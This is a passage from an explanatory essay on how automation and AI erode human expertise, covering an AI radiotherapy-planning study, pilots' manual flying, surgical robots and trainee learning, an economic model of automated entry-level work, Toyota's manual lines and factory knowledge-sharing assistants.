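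The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch during a workshop. The dosimetrists succeeded but took longer than they used to, and one participant spoke of having "unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart". Ehsan and colleagues give no times and had not timed the same people on a similar case before RadPlan arrived. The dosimetrists may have been slower because they had lost skill, or because the case was hard or the setting unfamiliar.

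Lack of practice is still a more plausible explanation here than for the Polish colonoscopy doctors, who regularly worked without AI. A dosimetrist who starts every routine case from RadPlan's draft may hardly ever make a complete plan by hand.

### What a rejection costs

The staff kept their formal authority throughout the year, since they could change or reject any plan RadPlan produced. The pump inspector can override her software with a click, but when an oncologist rejects a plan, the patient has none until somebody makes another. The slower the dosimetrists become at planning by hand, the longer the delay after a rejection and the more work it creates for colleagues. An oncologist's effective authority therefore depends partly on the dosimetrist's skill.

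An oncologist's judgment also depends on having plans to compare. If she sees three, she can weigh a slightly higher dose to the tumour against a slightly lower dose to the bowel. If she sees only RadPlan's, she can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge thought this was all an operator could do with a computer's decisions.

Some clinicians also became less inclined to use their authority. They deferred to RadPlan even when their experience suggested otherwise, and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. It is hard to tell whether this deference was justified, however, because nobody counted how often the clinicians or RadPlan were right when they disagreed. The physicist with self-doubts may have lost confidence without reason, or may have learned that RadPlan was usually right.

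Jafar and Jia propose removing the dosimetrist from most cases. An AI planner would draft the plan and the oncologist would ask it for changes in conversation, so planning would take minutes instead of days. Nobody has yet built the whole system. The oncologist would still approve or reject the plan and remain accountable. Human planners would handle the complex cases that the AI cannot, but would no longer have routine cases to practise on.

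The proposed system would also learn each doctor's preferences from the plans that doctor had approved, and would favour the plans the doctor was most likely to approve. This could save a lot of pointless revision. But if doctors have started to approve plans after a glance, the system will learn which plans pass a quick look, and a high approval rate will be even weaker evidence that the plans are good.

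### Unusual cases and newer staff

Trust in RadPlan varied with the case. When the tumour had a simple shape and a standard protocol applied, even sceptics thought it reasonable to accept the AI's plan. They were more careful with rare or complex cases. An oncologist with 20 years of experience ignored RadPlan's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy, because the plan did not account for the patient's circumstances.

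Ehsan and colleagues report that veterans seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan, while less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even in complex cases. They give no numbers, and some of their examples don't fit the pattern. The oncologist who noticed their intuition rusting in complex cases was a veteran, and the dosimetrist who tried fewer alternatives had ten years of experience.

Newer staff may be worse off in a way that can't be identified through interviews. Veterans can report a decline because they remember how quickly they used to work, but a dosimetrist who has always had RadPlan has no such memory and may feel perfectly competent. Some dosimetrists enter the job from programmes lasting only one to two years, according to the patient website RTAnswers, so formal training may not make up for the missing practice.

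### One plan a week without AI

A few participants found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan and called this "sharpening the blade". An oncologist spent one session a week outlining tumours and organs on scans by hand, and recorded it as "quality assurance for AI validation". The oncologist needed an official reason to do this, which suggests the hospital had set aside no time for practice.

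When another participant argued for such time in a workshop, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The department may lose less time than this reply suggests. Jafar and Jia cite a minimum staffing level of one planner for every 250 patients a year, or about five a week. Suppose each patient needs one plan and a handmade plan takes one unit of time. Five handmade plans take 5 units, and five plans with RadPlan take 4.25. Four with RadPlan and one by hand take 4.4, so the department still saves 12%. If planners have become 20% slower by hand, the mixed week takes 4.6 units and the saving falls to 8%, which is a reason to start the practice early.

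A planner can also check RadPlan by finishing a manual plan before opening the AI's, then comparing the two organ by organ. Ehsan and colleagues do not report whether anyone did this.

### Predicting the AI's plan

One physicist turned prediction into a weekly bet. Before running RadPlan on a case, team members guessed what it would produce, and whoever came closest won a coffee from the others. The exercise takes minutes rather than hours, and everyone has to form a view of the case before seeing the AI's plan.

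However, the bet rewards people for matching RadPlan's output, even when that output is wrong. Suppose the team guesses what share of a patient's bladder will receive more than half the prescribed dose. One person guesses 20%, another guesses 25%, and RadPlan's plan gives 24%, so the second person wins. But if a careful planner could have brought the share down to 18%, the first person understood the case better. The team could correct for this by scoring guesses against the final, revised plan, or by discussing every large gap between a guess and RadPlan's output.

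Prediction is also a weaker safeguard in daily work than it may seem, since people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still accept the AI's when it is wrong. The better reason to have people predict is that it gives them regular feedback on their judgment, which approving a finished plan does not.

### A record of who changed what, when and why

The researchers, Ehsan and colleagues, introduced the third countermeasure after staff voiced concern about accepting suggestions they could not explain. They added a panel beside RadPlan's dose predictions that lists who did what on a case, when and why. Staff had criticised and revised mock-ups of the panel in the third month. Only clinicians could see the entries, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the entries separate from its performance figures.

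An entry might explain, for instance, that a patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, which RadPlan could not know from its data. This is relational tacit knowledge, so it fits easily into such a record. An oncologist's sense that a plan looks wrong is harder to enter under "why". (A later section covers more ambitious attempts to store operators' know-how.)

Participants said the record helped them judge when to rely on RadPlan, and that seeing colleagues override it made them notice their own quick approvals. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that RadPlan had missed. This is one person's statement, and the study doesn't report how many plans there were or how many violations everyone missed.

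The team also used the record to prevent a staff cut. This gave clinicians a good reason to keep writing in it, but also to record RadPlan's failures more diligently than its successes. A dosimetrist who later tried out the researchers' ideas described each documented rejection as part of a case file showing why the dosimetrist was needed.

The display does not seem to have preserved manual skill. It was in use by about the middle of the year, yet around the ninth month the dosimetrists reported that they were working more slowly. They might have slowed even more without it, but reading a colleague's reasons does not give a dosimetrist practice in making plans.

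### Which countermeasures anyone evaluated

Staff and researchers developed further routines in the workshops, which Ehsan and colleagues collected in a framework of questions and safeguards. They then tested the framework with seven radiotherapy staff who were new to the study and ten people from software development.

| Countermeasure | Use during the year | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One plan a week without RadPlan | One participant's habit | None |
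| Guessing RadPlan's output first | One physicist's bet with the team | None |
| Record of who changed what, when and why | Part of RadPlan's screen | Opinions in interviews and workshops |
| Monthly planning without AI, a red dot for instant approvals, a second clinician's written reasons | Proposals | One workshop with an invented scenario |

In the radiotherapy workshop, the seven participants imagined a department in which a junior dosimetrist had stopped making alternative plans. They decided that an instant approval of a borderline plan should trigger a review without AI, and that if a plan lacked written reasons, a second clinician had to supply them before anyone could complete it. They expected these rules to give clinicians back control of complex decisions. The software group worked through a similar case about billing code. Participants in both workshops found the ideas usable,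 but neither group tried them on real work.

The rule about written reasons is promising in one respect, because it puts the extra work on people who approve a plan without explanation, whereas the *Bias in the Loop* experiment put it on people who reported an error.

### How far to trust the interviews

Ehsan and colleagues asked participants how sharp their intuition felt and whether they had strategies to avoid losing their skills. Questions like these encourage people to report skill loss. The participant list marks 24 people as interviewed, and there were 24 interviews, so each person apparently gave only one. The late interviews therefore came from different people than the early ones and cannot show how an individual's view changed, though the workshops and think-aloud sessions could. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. For example, the person who made a weekly plan by hand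 is an oncologist in the text and a physicist in the participant list.

People are also poor judges of their own skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had retained a high degree of skill, but their flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. If radiotherapy staff make the same mistake, their skills have declined more than they think. But clinicians who worry that managers will see them as expensive supervisors of an AI have a reason to stress how much skill they are losing, so they could instead overstate the decline.

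The study had no comparison group of clinicians working without RadPlan, and the caseload grew during the year. The strongest evidence is the researchers' direct observation that dosimetrists accepted first drafts they would once have reworked. The claim that manual skill declined is plausible, but the researchers did not measure skill.

Changes in planners' skill would be easier to measure than changes in colonoscopists' skill, because a planner can work on an old case without affecting a patient, and several planners can work on the same one. A hospital could give its dosimetrists archived cases of similar difficulty before the software arrives and every few months afterwards, record their times, and have oncologists score the plans without knowing who made them or when. A hospital group with five sites could also introduce the software later at some of them, for comparison.

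### What airlines do about manual flying

Jafar and Jia compare the oncologist's future role to that of a pilot, who manages the automation but keeps the authority to decide. Airlines have had longer to deal with the loss of practice that comes with this role. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the current advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually takeoff and landing.

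The FAA recommends that pilots practise flying by hand in simulators and on ordinary flights. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival occasionally, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides when, considering the weather, traffic, the crew's experience and the aircraft's condition. Airlines should also test manual flying regularly, including in situations pilots do not expect, because a pilot can do well on a familiar exercise without having the underlying skill. A test should continue to a logical end, which for a fault in the controls usually means a landing. The advice is not binding, but separate rules require airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, such as a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

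The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) also encourages manual flying on ordinary flights "when feasible", but calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It asks airlines to use flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger deviations, and to adjust their policies if needed. This advice isn't mandatory either. European airlines' policies range from full automation except at takeoff and landing to switching automation off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

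A hospital has less reason for such caution, since colleagues can check a manual plan before treatment. A department that loses its planning AI also has hours or days to take over, while a pilot may have only seconds. A long outage would still delay treatment.

The FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota of one manual plan a week also lacks such evidence, so a hospital would do better to test its planners and set the amount of practice by the results. If practice were left entirely to individuals, newer dosimetrists, who need it most, might avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, includes the comment that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones.

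Research on pilots also suggests which skills need practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who rarely practised, but their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display did not. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which had 126 pilots fly an approach by hand, found that automation also erodes fine motor skills. Planning radiation treatment is mostly mental work, like keeping track of a position, so the skill may fade in a similar way.

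Practice also depends on what managers do with the results. Halldale reports that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear the airline's flight data monitoring will flag their deviations. One respondent wrote, "They don't want to show up as being the bad guys." EASA recommends this monitoring as a safeguard. A hospital that times its dosimetrists' handmade plans could create the same fear, especially if the times reach the administrators who decide on staffing.

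## Surgical robots and the training of beginners

People who start work after a machine has arrived may never acquire the kind of skill that the dosimetrists felt they were losing. EU-OSHA expects this to happen to inexperienced inspectors at the German X-ray factory, but nobody followed them to check. Matt Beane, now at the University of California, Santa Barbara, followed beginners in hospitals where expert surgeons had begun to operate with robots.

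### Learning by shared work

Surgeons sum up their training as "See one, do one, teach one". A trainee watches an expert, helps with the easier parts of an operation, and moves on to harder and riskier parts under close supervision. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) gives the example of Kristen, a senior resident (a doctor in the later years of surgical training). In an open prostate operation, she leads the delicate dissection around the nerves while the attending surgeon, the expert in charge, guides her. Both surgeons have their hands inside the patient. Later he backs away and she closes the wound, letting a junior resident who has been watching over her shoulder do the final line of stitches.

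Both trainees get work near the limit of what they can do. If the junior resident pulls a stitch too tight, Kristen can tell him before he makes the next one. The attending may be unable to explain in advance how firmly to hold a piece of tissue, but he can notice when Kristen holds it too firmly and correct her immediately. Working side by side also passes on relational tacit knowledge, because an expert often discovers that a beginner lacks some information only when the beginner makes a mistake.

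An open operation mostly takes two people, so the attending needs the resident's labour, and the resident learns in exchange. The teaching therefore does not depend on the attending's generosity. Other occupations rely on similar arrangements. Beane cites a 2011 Accenture survey in which only one in five workers had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years.

### When the expert can operate alone

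The surgical robot in Beane's research has four arms, which hold the instruments, and makes no decisions. A surgeon controls the arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient, so one person can do work that used to take two. Surgeons in the United States performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

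Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018; in print 2019) combines a two-year comparison of how trainees learned open and robotic surgery at five hospitals with later interviews about surgical learning at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In an article for general readers, Beane (2018) says he watched hundreds of operations.

Approved training methods worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery. In Beane's example, Kristen assists at a four-hour robotic prostate operation six months after the open one. She will be lucky to control the robot for more than 15 minutes, or about 6% of the time. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that residents sometimes get only five or ten minutes. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane as saying that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

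The practice residents did get was also worse. An attending can take back control by tapping a touch screen, and everyone in the room sees it happen. Beane calls the result "helicopter" teaching, in which residents receive frequent public corrections and repeatedly lose control of the robot. They have less chance to make a small mistake and recover from it, an experience he considers necessary for learning.

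Residents also learn less by watching robotic surgery. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that a resident sees the robot's arms move but not the surgeon's hands and feet. The resident cannot see when the surgeon disengages the controls to reposition a hand or presses a pedal to switch arms, and has to infer these movements from the screen.

The attending has a good reason to keep control each time, because Kristen would be slower and make more mistakes, and the patient on the table gains nothing from her training. Her future patients are worse off, because she will have had less practice. Beginners can therefore fail to learn a skill even though nobody has decided to stop teaching it.

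Residents struggled partly because they lost hands-on time, but also because hospitals added robotic surgery to a curriculum that already included open surgery, without enough time to learn both thoroughly. Beane found that residents often mastered neither, so some would probably have struggled even if the robot had required two surgeons.

### The residents who learned anyway

A minority of residents did become competent, through practices that broke norms or policies but that hospitals tolerated. Beane calls this "shadow learning". Some residents had concentrated on robotic surgery since medical school, at the expense of general training. Successful residents spent long hours on simulators and watched recorded operations on YouTube, although their profession valued practice on real cases. They found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

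Some residents got to operate by seeking out less expert teachers. Urology has used robots more than any other specialty, so urology residents rotated into departments where the attendings knew less about robotic surgery. These attendings assumed that the residents had learned from the best, let them operate and even asked their advice. They were also less able to notice the mistakes they were there to correct, so they had formal authority over the operation but little effective authority.

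Residents had safer methods as well. Some took technical questions to experienced scrub technicians, who prepare the instruments and see the whole operation, including the parts hidden from the surgeon at the console. Others annotated and shared recordings of expert operations. They learned from annotating because they had to identify each phase, technique and mistake.

*Shadow Learning* links these practices to surgeons who specialise too narrowly and to a shrinking supply of experts relative to demand. According to UC Santa Barbara, residents finished their training licensed to use the robot, but many lacked crucial skills. Beane's observations are good evidence of how the work changed, but weaker evidence of what made the minority succeed, because residents who sought out extra practice may also have been more talented or determined than the rest.

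### Second consoles and simulators

A second console lets a resident sit at the controls while the attending operates, and the two can in principle share the robot's arms. But InsideHook reports that Beane never saw an attending give a resident simultaneous control.

The console lets an instructor see exactly what a beginner sees, which is impossible in open surgery because two people cannot look from the same position. At a 2026 robotics course for residents, described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, the instructor shared the resident's view and could point to the next step on a touch screen. The shared view helps a beginner recognise anatomy and plan a cut, but it does not show how the expert's hands move. The account comes from the university, and representatives of the manufacturer, Intuitive, attended the course, so it is better evidence of what the equipment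 can do than of how much residents learn.

How surgeons teach may matter as much as the equipment. *Comparing observed and preferred instruction in robotic surgery* found that teaching in the operating room differed substantially from the teaching people said they preferred. It recommends that surgeons explain the reasons for what they do and describe upcoming steps so that trainees can plan their part, neither of which requires new technology.

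Simulators avoid the conflict between the patient's interests and the trainee's. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) describes Osso VR, which lets trainees practise procedures anywhere with a virtual-reality headset. Trainees can repeat a difficult step many times and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Beane nevertheless recommends that beginners get to struggle near their limits in real rather than simulated work, and Bainbridge's point that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults applies to surgical simulators too.

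*Behind the pattern* (Wang, Woelfel and colleagues, 2024), a study of residents' autonomy, still describes robotic surgery as typically needing only one operating surgeon. Because the attending no longer needs residents' help, a hospital that wants them to operate has to reserve part of the operation for them.

### Junior analysts at an investment bank

AI can take work away from beginners even where no robot is involved. Beane describes research by Callen Anthony of New York University at an investment bank where senior partners used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts increasingly just pulled reports from the software and passed them on. This saved the partners time and kept inexperienced people away from clients, but the juniors no longer learned how to value a company.

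One group ignored the new routine, and its juniors and partners did the analysis together. The work took longer and included mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors came to understand the whole valuation, and they discovered that valuations of the same company could differ by billions of dollars depending on the software. Training them also improved oversight of the software, because the bank might never have noticed these differences if the juniors had only forwarded reports.

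### Ide's model of automated entry-level work

The partners who worked alone saved time immediately, but this would hurt the bank later, when it needed new partners. Ide (2025) builds an economic model of this tradeoff in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*.

People in the model spend one period as novices and the next as experts. An expert's output depends on their skill and requires a fixed amount of routine work by novices or machines. Experts pay a fee to rent machines, while they pay novices a wage and also have to supervise them. Each additional task an expert gives novices is harder to supervise than the last.

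Novices learn through this work. On each task, a novice meets a randomly chosen expert and absorbs that expert's skill. Each novice also has an idea of their own, which may be better or worse than what they have learned. They enter the next period with the best skill from either source.

From one generation to the next, society's tacit knowledge is multiplied by (*L* + *ν*)^*θ*. Here *L* is the amount of routine work each novice does, *ν* is the contribution of new ideas, and *θ* reflects how widely experts differ in skill. Suppose there are no new ideas. If each novice meets one expert, the next generation is on average as skilled as the last. Knowledge grows if novices meet more experts, because they can copy the best of them, and shrinks if they meet fewer.

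Novices accept low wages because the work teaches them something valuable. But they have no savings, so their wage cannot fall below zero. At a wage of zero, an expert gives novices tasks until supervising one more task would cost as much as a machine. The amount of work novices get is then *L* = *ρ*/*c*, where *ρ* is the price of a machine and *c* is the rate at which supervision gets harder. Novices therefore get less work when machines are cheaper.

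The table applies these formulas to Ide's illustrative values, with *c* = 1, *θ* = 0.5, no new ideas and three units of routine work per expert.

| Price of a machine | Routine work done by novices | Knowledge of the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.20 of 3 units | 9.5% higher |
| 1.05 | 1.05 of 3 units | 2.5% higher |
| 0.75 | 0.75 of 3 units | 13.4% lower |

At the lowest price, the decline reinforces itself. The next experts have less to teach, so novices want higher wages to work for them, which makes machines even more attractive.

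Today's experts gain as soon as machines get cheaper, and they will have retired by the time the loss of skill appears. Novices would pay to take the machines' place, but they lack the money and cannot borrow against skills they have yet to acquire. The market therefore automates more beginners' work than is good for society, even if everyone acts sensibly. A novice's wage need not literally be zero; Ide compares a zero wage to the long hours that junior lawyers and bankers work relative to their pay.

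The model fits surgery only loosely. Ide describes the robot as doing residents' tasks such as stitching, whereas in Beane's account the attending uses the robot to stitch. The incentive is still similar, because in both cases the expert can manage without a beginner.

### What the growth figures mean

Ide also estimates how much economic growth the United States could lose. He assumes that output per person grows 2% a year and that each period lasts 20 years, and he attributes 65% of growth to the spread of tacit knowledge. With *θ* = 0.5, novices' work makes up 0.65², or about 42%, of the sum *L* + *ν*. Automating 30% of this work reduces the sum to about 87.3% of its former size. Spread over 20 years, this reduction multiplies the annual growth factor by 0.873^(0.5/20), or 0.9966, so growth falls from 2% to about 1.65%.

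Ide combines such losses with other economists' forecasts of the immediate gains from AI. The table gives output relative to an economy without the automation.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Growth lost per year | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years | Losses overtake gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.7% higher | 3.8% lower | About year 29 |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7.0% higher | 19.8% lower | About year 35 |

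In this economy, output per person would still grow to about 5.8 times today's level after a century in the 30% scenario, compared with about 7.2 times without automation.

These results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. If *θ* is 0.28, a value from another study, the annual loss in the 30% scenario falls from 0.35 points to about 0.1. The 65% figure is also a rough guess. Ide took the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubled it, assuming that spread within a country matters as much. Neither estimate measures what beginners learn from experts at work. Ide says the exercise is not a formal calibration or a forecast.

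The calculation also leaves out new kinds of junior jobs and any boost that AI gives to innovation. It assumes that all entry-level tasks teach equally well, but automating work that teaches nothing would do no harm. In another version of the paper, Ide adds the possibility that machines free enough of an expert's time to let them take on more projects and therefore more novices. That version also shows that counting entry-level jobs can mislead, because beginners learn less if jobs move from the best experts to weaker ones, even when the total number of jobs stays the same.

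### AI as a tutor for beginners

AI might also teach beginners what they no longer learn from experts. Ide extends the model to include AI "co-pilots", which, for a fee, raise the performance of any expert less skilled than the AI to the AI's level. If human learning has broken down, output settles at the AI's level instead of the lowest human level. But novices who expect this help have less reason to learn, so an economy that would have kept growing without co-pilots can stagnate.

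This result depends on co-pilots helping people perform without teaching them anything. Ide assumes that the AI's reasoning is opaque, so novices learn only from an expert's own skill. An AI tutor that could explain its advice might spread knowledge faster than experts do, since it could work with every beginner at once. Ide acknowledges this possibility but does not model it.

Experiments show that AI often helps beginners most. Ide cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15% on average and by 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. In a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, the correlation between a person's performance on one task and the next was 0.41 without AI and 0.14 with it, which suggests AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers.

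Learning can be measured only when people work without an assistant, so higher output with one is not yet evidence of it. The less experienced Norwegian colonoscopy doctors found more polyps with AI but did not clearly keep the gain after it was removed. However, a tool that marks polyps gives doctors the answer, whereas a tutor would let them look first and then explain what they had missed. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against relying on ordinary assistance to train people, but it provides little evidence about tools designed to teach.

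Beane suggests that AI could teach surgical trainees when they struggle and advise their mentors on how and when to help. According to IEEE Spectrum, he and Juho Kim are also building a shared library of surgical videos that users can annotate, much as some residents did on their own. An AI tutor could correct a trainee practising on a simulator when no attending is available, but it would not by itself give the trainee more time at the controls in a real operation.

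### Toyota's manual lines

Around 2011, Toyota tried to restore hands-on practice by setting up work areas in its Japanese factories where people made parts by hand, and within about three years it had roughly 100 of them, according to a 2014 news report reposted on MyCarForum. The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) reports that the company's president had asked Mitsuru Kawai, who had worked at Toyota for half a century, to promote craftsmanship. When Kawai was a novice, workers called the masters "gods" because they could make anything.

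Kawai's reasoning closely resembles Bainbridge's. He explained a decade later in Toyota Times, the company's news site, that better machines had reduced defects and stoppages, leaving workers fewer chances to learn how to solve them. He feared that people would come to think making things meant pushing a button. In his view, a robot's welding can improve only if somebody at the factory can weld better than the robot.

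Toyota meant the manual lines to improve the automated ones. Workers made a part by hand, looked for wasted material and movement, and used what they learned to reprogram the machines. At the Motomachi plant, 760 robots still took part in 96% of the production process, according to the NZ Herald. Jobs & Hire's *In among the robots, veteran Toyota staffer says manual labor is key* (2015) reports that workers hand-forged even the model for Toyota's new shared car platform.

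The NZ Herald reports that Toyota's Honsha plant cut material waste in crankshaft production by about 10% and made the production line 96% shorter than three years earlier. Kawai also credited manual work with improvements to axle beams and chassis parts. Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, on a construction company's website, reports that the basic manual line eventually needed half as much floor space, and that productivity and quality improved on the automated lines.

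These figures come from Toyota or from admirers of its methods, and none of the accounts compares the plant with a similar one that had no manual line. Honsha was also improving long before then. Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes* describes Kawai's career-long target, apparently a 2% rise in labour efficiency every month. A plant that met it would double its efficiency in three years without any new programme. The manual lines may have helped Honsha keep up that pace, but the published results do not show how much.

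Toyota still trains people in manual skills. It describes workshops where master craftsmen and junior colleagues make things together without blueprints, and where staff build a prototype hybrid motor by hand. On one engine line, according to a 2023 report in Assembly, up to three specialists look for machines they can replace with simple mechanisms based on manual operations. It is unclear from these accounts how many of the 100 or so manual work areas remain.

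Some manual work has since gone back to robots. Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* describes a line that attaches pistons to connecting rods. The plant began trying to introduce robots there in 2008 but returned to manual work because Toyota needed its skilled maintenance staff at new factories abroad. The remaining employees developed tools that could double or triple their efficiency. Robots took over the line in January 2025, and it went from three operators to none.

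## Recording operators' know-how in two factories

Toyota tried to preserve manual skill by having people practise it. Another approach is to record what experienced workers know, so that others can look it up when those workers are off shift or have retired. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-year test of this approach at two European detergent factories.

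The factories' production lines switch between more than a hundred detergents as orders change. They run for three eight-hour shifts a day, usually with two operators on each line. An operator who works out why the filling machine is foaming may have gone home by the time it foams again. The managers had noticed large differences in performance between shifts, and wanted faster production and shorter training.

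### How the assistant stores and finds a solution

The researchers tested four versions of an assistant with 40 people, a few of whom only observed, and analysed 251 of their comments.

| Phase | Assistant | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher playing the assistant over a headset at the line | Six operators |
| 2 | A text chatbot connected to a simulated line | Eleven operators and managers |
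| 3 | A voice and text assistant with live machine data, partly based on a language model | Five operators and three managers |
| 4 | A chatbot based on a language model, with a form for reporting problems | Eight operators and five managers |

In the last version, an operator who has solved a problem fills in a form with its location, a description, the cause and the solution. Optional fields let the operator ask "why" up to five times to find the cause. The language model checks whether the reasoning makes sense and agrees with earlier entries. An employee with special access rights then approves the report, which adds it to the collection.

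The next operator with a problem types a question in ordinary words. The program searches the collection by meaning, so a question about foam could find a report about bubbles at the nozzle. It passes the best matches to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant shows advice from operators' reports separately from advice in the official documents, and the operator can open the source of either.

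### What operators and managers thought

Participants agreed that sharing solutions to machine faults was worthwhile, and generally expected beginners to benefit most. One manager said the factory lost a few hours every week on problems somebody had already solved. An operator put the loss at about half an hour a day for one team on one line, or 6% of a shift. Both figures are estimates of the time an assistant could save, and nobody measured the actual savings.

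The main worry was upkeep. One operator said updating earlier systems took "so many man-hours, and you just don't have those". The factory's standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004, and tablets bought for documentation had never been widely adopted. Some operators said that running the line left no time for reports, while managers said they often saw operators idle. A language model can make reports quicker to write and easier to find, but its answers can't take into account a change a mechanic made to the machine last week unless somebody records it.

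Some faults were also hard to put into words. Participants suggested using pictures for mechanical problems, and one operator said that some faults have no error code. Searching by meaning helps when people describe the same fault differently, but it doesn't help if they can't describe the fault at all.

The researchers installed cameras that tracked where operators stood, so that the assistant could suggest the nearest machine and operators could type less. The system recorded each person as an anonymous 18-point skeleton, and factory staff had no access to the data. The works council had approved the tracking, but somebody put a sticker over a camera. Managers wanted the tracking repaired, but the researchers treated the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off. Another operator had wanted more cameras to cover the whole line. Kernan Freire and colleagues concluded that people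 may not feel safe opposing such a system openly, even after their representatives have agreed to it.

Managers and operators also disagreed about what the assistant should teach. Senior managers wanted everyone to follow a single best practice. One operator replied that the team always adjusted to the product and the state of the line, for example by running a foaming detergent more slowly. Another wanted to know how colleagues reached higher speeds. Because the disagreement over tuning the machines was so strong, the researchers concentrated on faults instead.

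Most tests lasted half an hour or less, and nobody used the assistant for long in ordinary work, so the study doesn't show whether operators would keep the entries up to date. A better-known system, Xerox's Eureka, suggests that they might. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite this database of repair tips, which Xerox built with its service engineers and which reportedly saved the company $100 million.

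### What the form leaves out

The researchers tried to record only knowledge that people can readily put into words. Much of this is relational tacit knowledge, which goes unspoken because nobody has asked about it. For instance, one operator restarted a stopped line by pouring water over a canister, a trick that appears in no manual.

Operators may leave even this kind of knowledge out of the form. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators asked to write learning material described the standard procedures and left out their informal knowledge. An approval step could have the same effect, since an operator may hesitate to send an unofficial trick to someone who can reject it.

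The form is even less suited to tuning, which depends on the room temperature, the raw materials and the behaviour of the product. An experienced operator may slow the line because the foam looks wrong, without being able to say what has changed. Reading a stored solution also doesn't prepare a beginner to recognise when to use it. A beginner who reads about the water trick still has to judge whether the canister is stuck for the same reason and whether water is safe near the product.

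The researchers suggest that experts might recognise an answer the language model has invented, while beginners might not. This is a problem because beginners would benefit most from the assistant.

### Interviews that reconstruct decisions

Engineers had a similar problem with expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Early examples date from the 1970s, and by the late 1980s researchers were discussing a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the slow and costly work of getting rules from the specialists. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts who explain a procedure to beginners typically omit about 70% of the critical decisions, probably because they make those decisions unconsciously. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, experts may then fill the gaps with faulty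 assumptions.

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for recovering such decisions. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* describes how researchers observe people at work, ask them to think aloud, prompt their memory with questions and review critical incidents with them. At the detergent factory, an interviewer might ask about last Tuesday's foam rather than foam in general, including what the operator noticed first and what would have made him do something else.

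The neonatal paper cites an assessment in which these methods led surgical experts to describe 22% more steps, a useful gain but far too small to recover everything if experts normally omit 70%. It also cites a meta-analysis that found an effect on learning of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught from such interviews would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* includes some weaker evidence, from five studies in which trainees knew more after the training than before. These studies had no comparison group, and almost any teaching would produce some improvement.

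Language models could make interviews cheaper. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for the energy sector that combines thinking aloud with structured interviews and turns experts' answers into searchable entries. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI agent that tries to find out what a company's data table means. The agent questions one employee, updates its description, scores the result and decides what to ask next. If the employee mentions a colleague who may know more, it then questions that colleague. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without reaching the only specialist.

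But the employees were language models too, and the missing knowledge was facts about columns in a table. Zuin and colleagues tested whether an agent can find scattered facts in a company where employees answer its questions. A real operator may be too busy to answer, may distrust the interviewer, or may not know how to explain what he does.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether a model could use AI-conducted interviews with 46 people to predict their choices in 25 dilemmas. Tailored follow-up questions helped the model infer people's personalities but did not improve its predictions of their choices. The interviews revealed general dispositions, but not the rules people used to choose between options. The dilemmas did not test job skill, but the result is a reason to ask experts about specific decisions, as cognitive task analysis does.

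### Learning from records of skilled work

An AI can also learn from skilled people's past work, even if they never explain it. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than 20 companies, found firms using AI to predict what their specialists might have said, based on what those specialists had produced.

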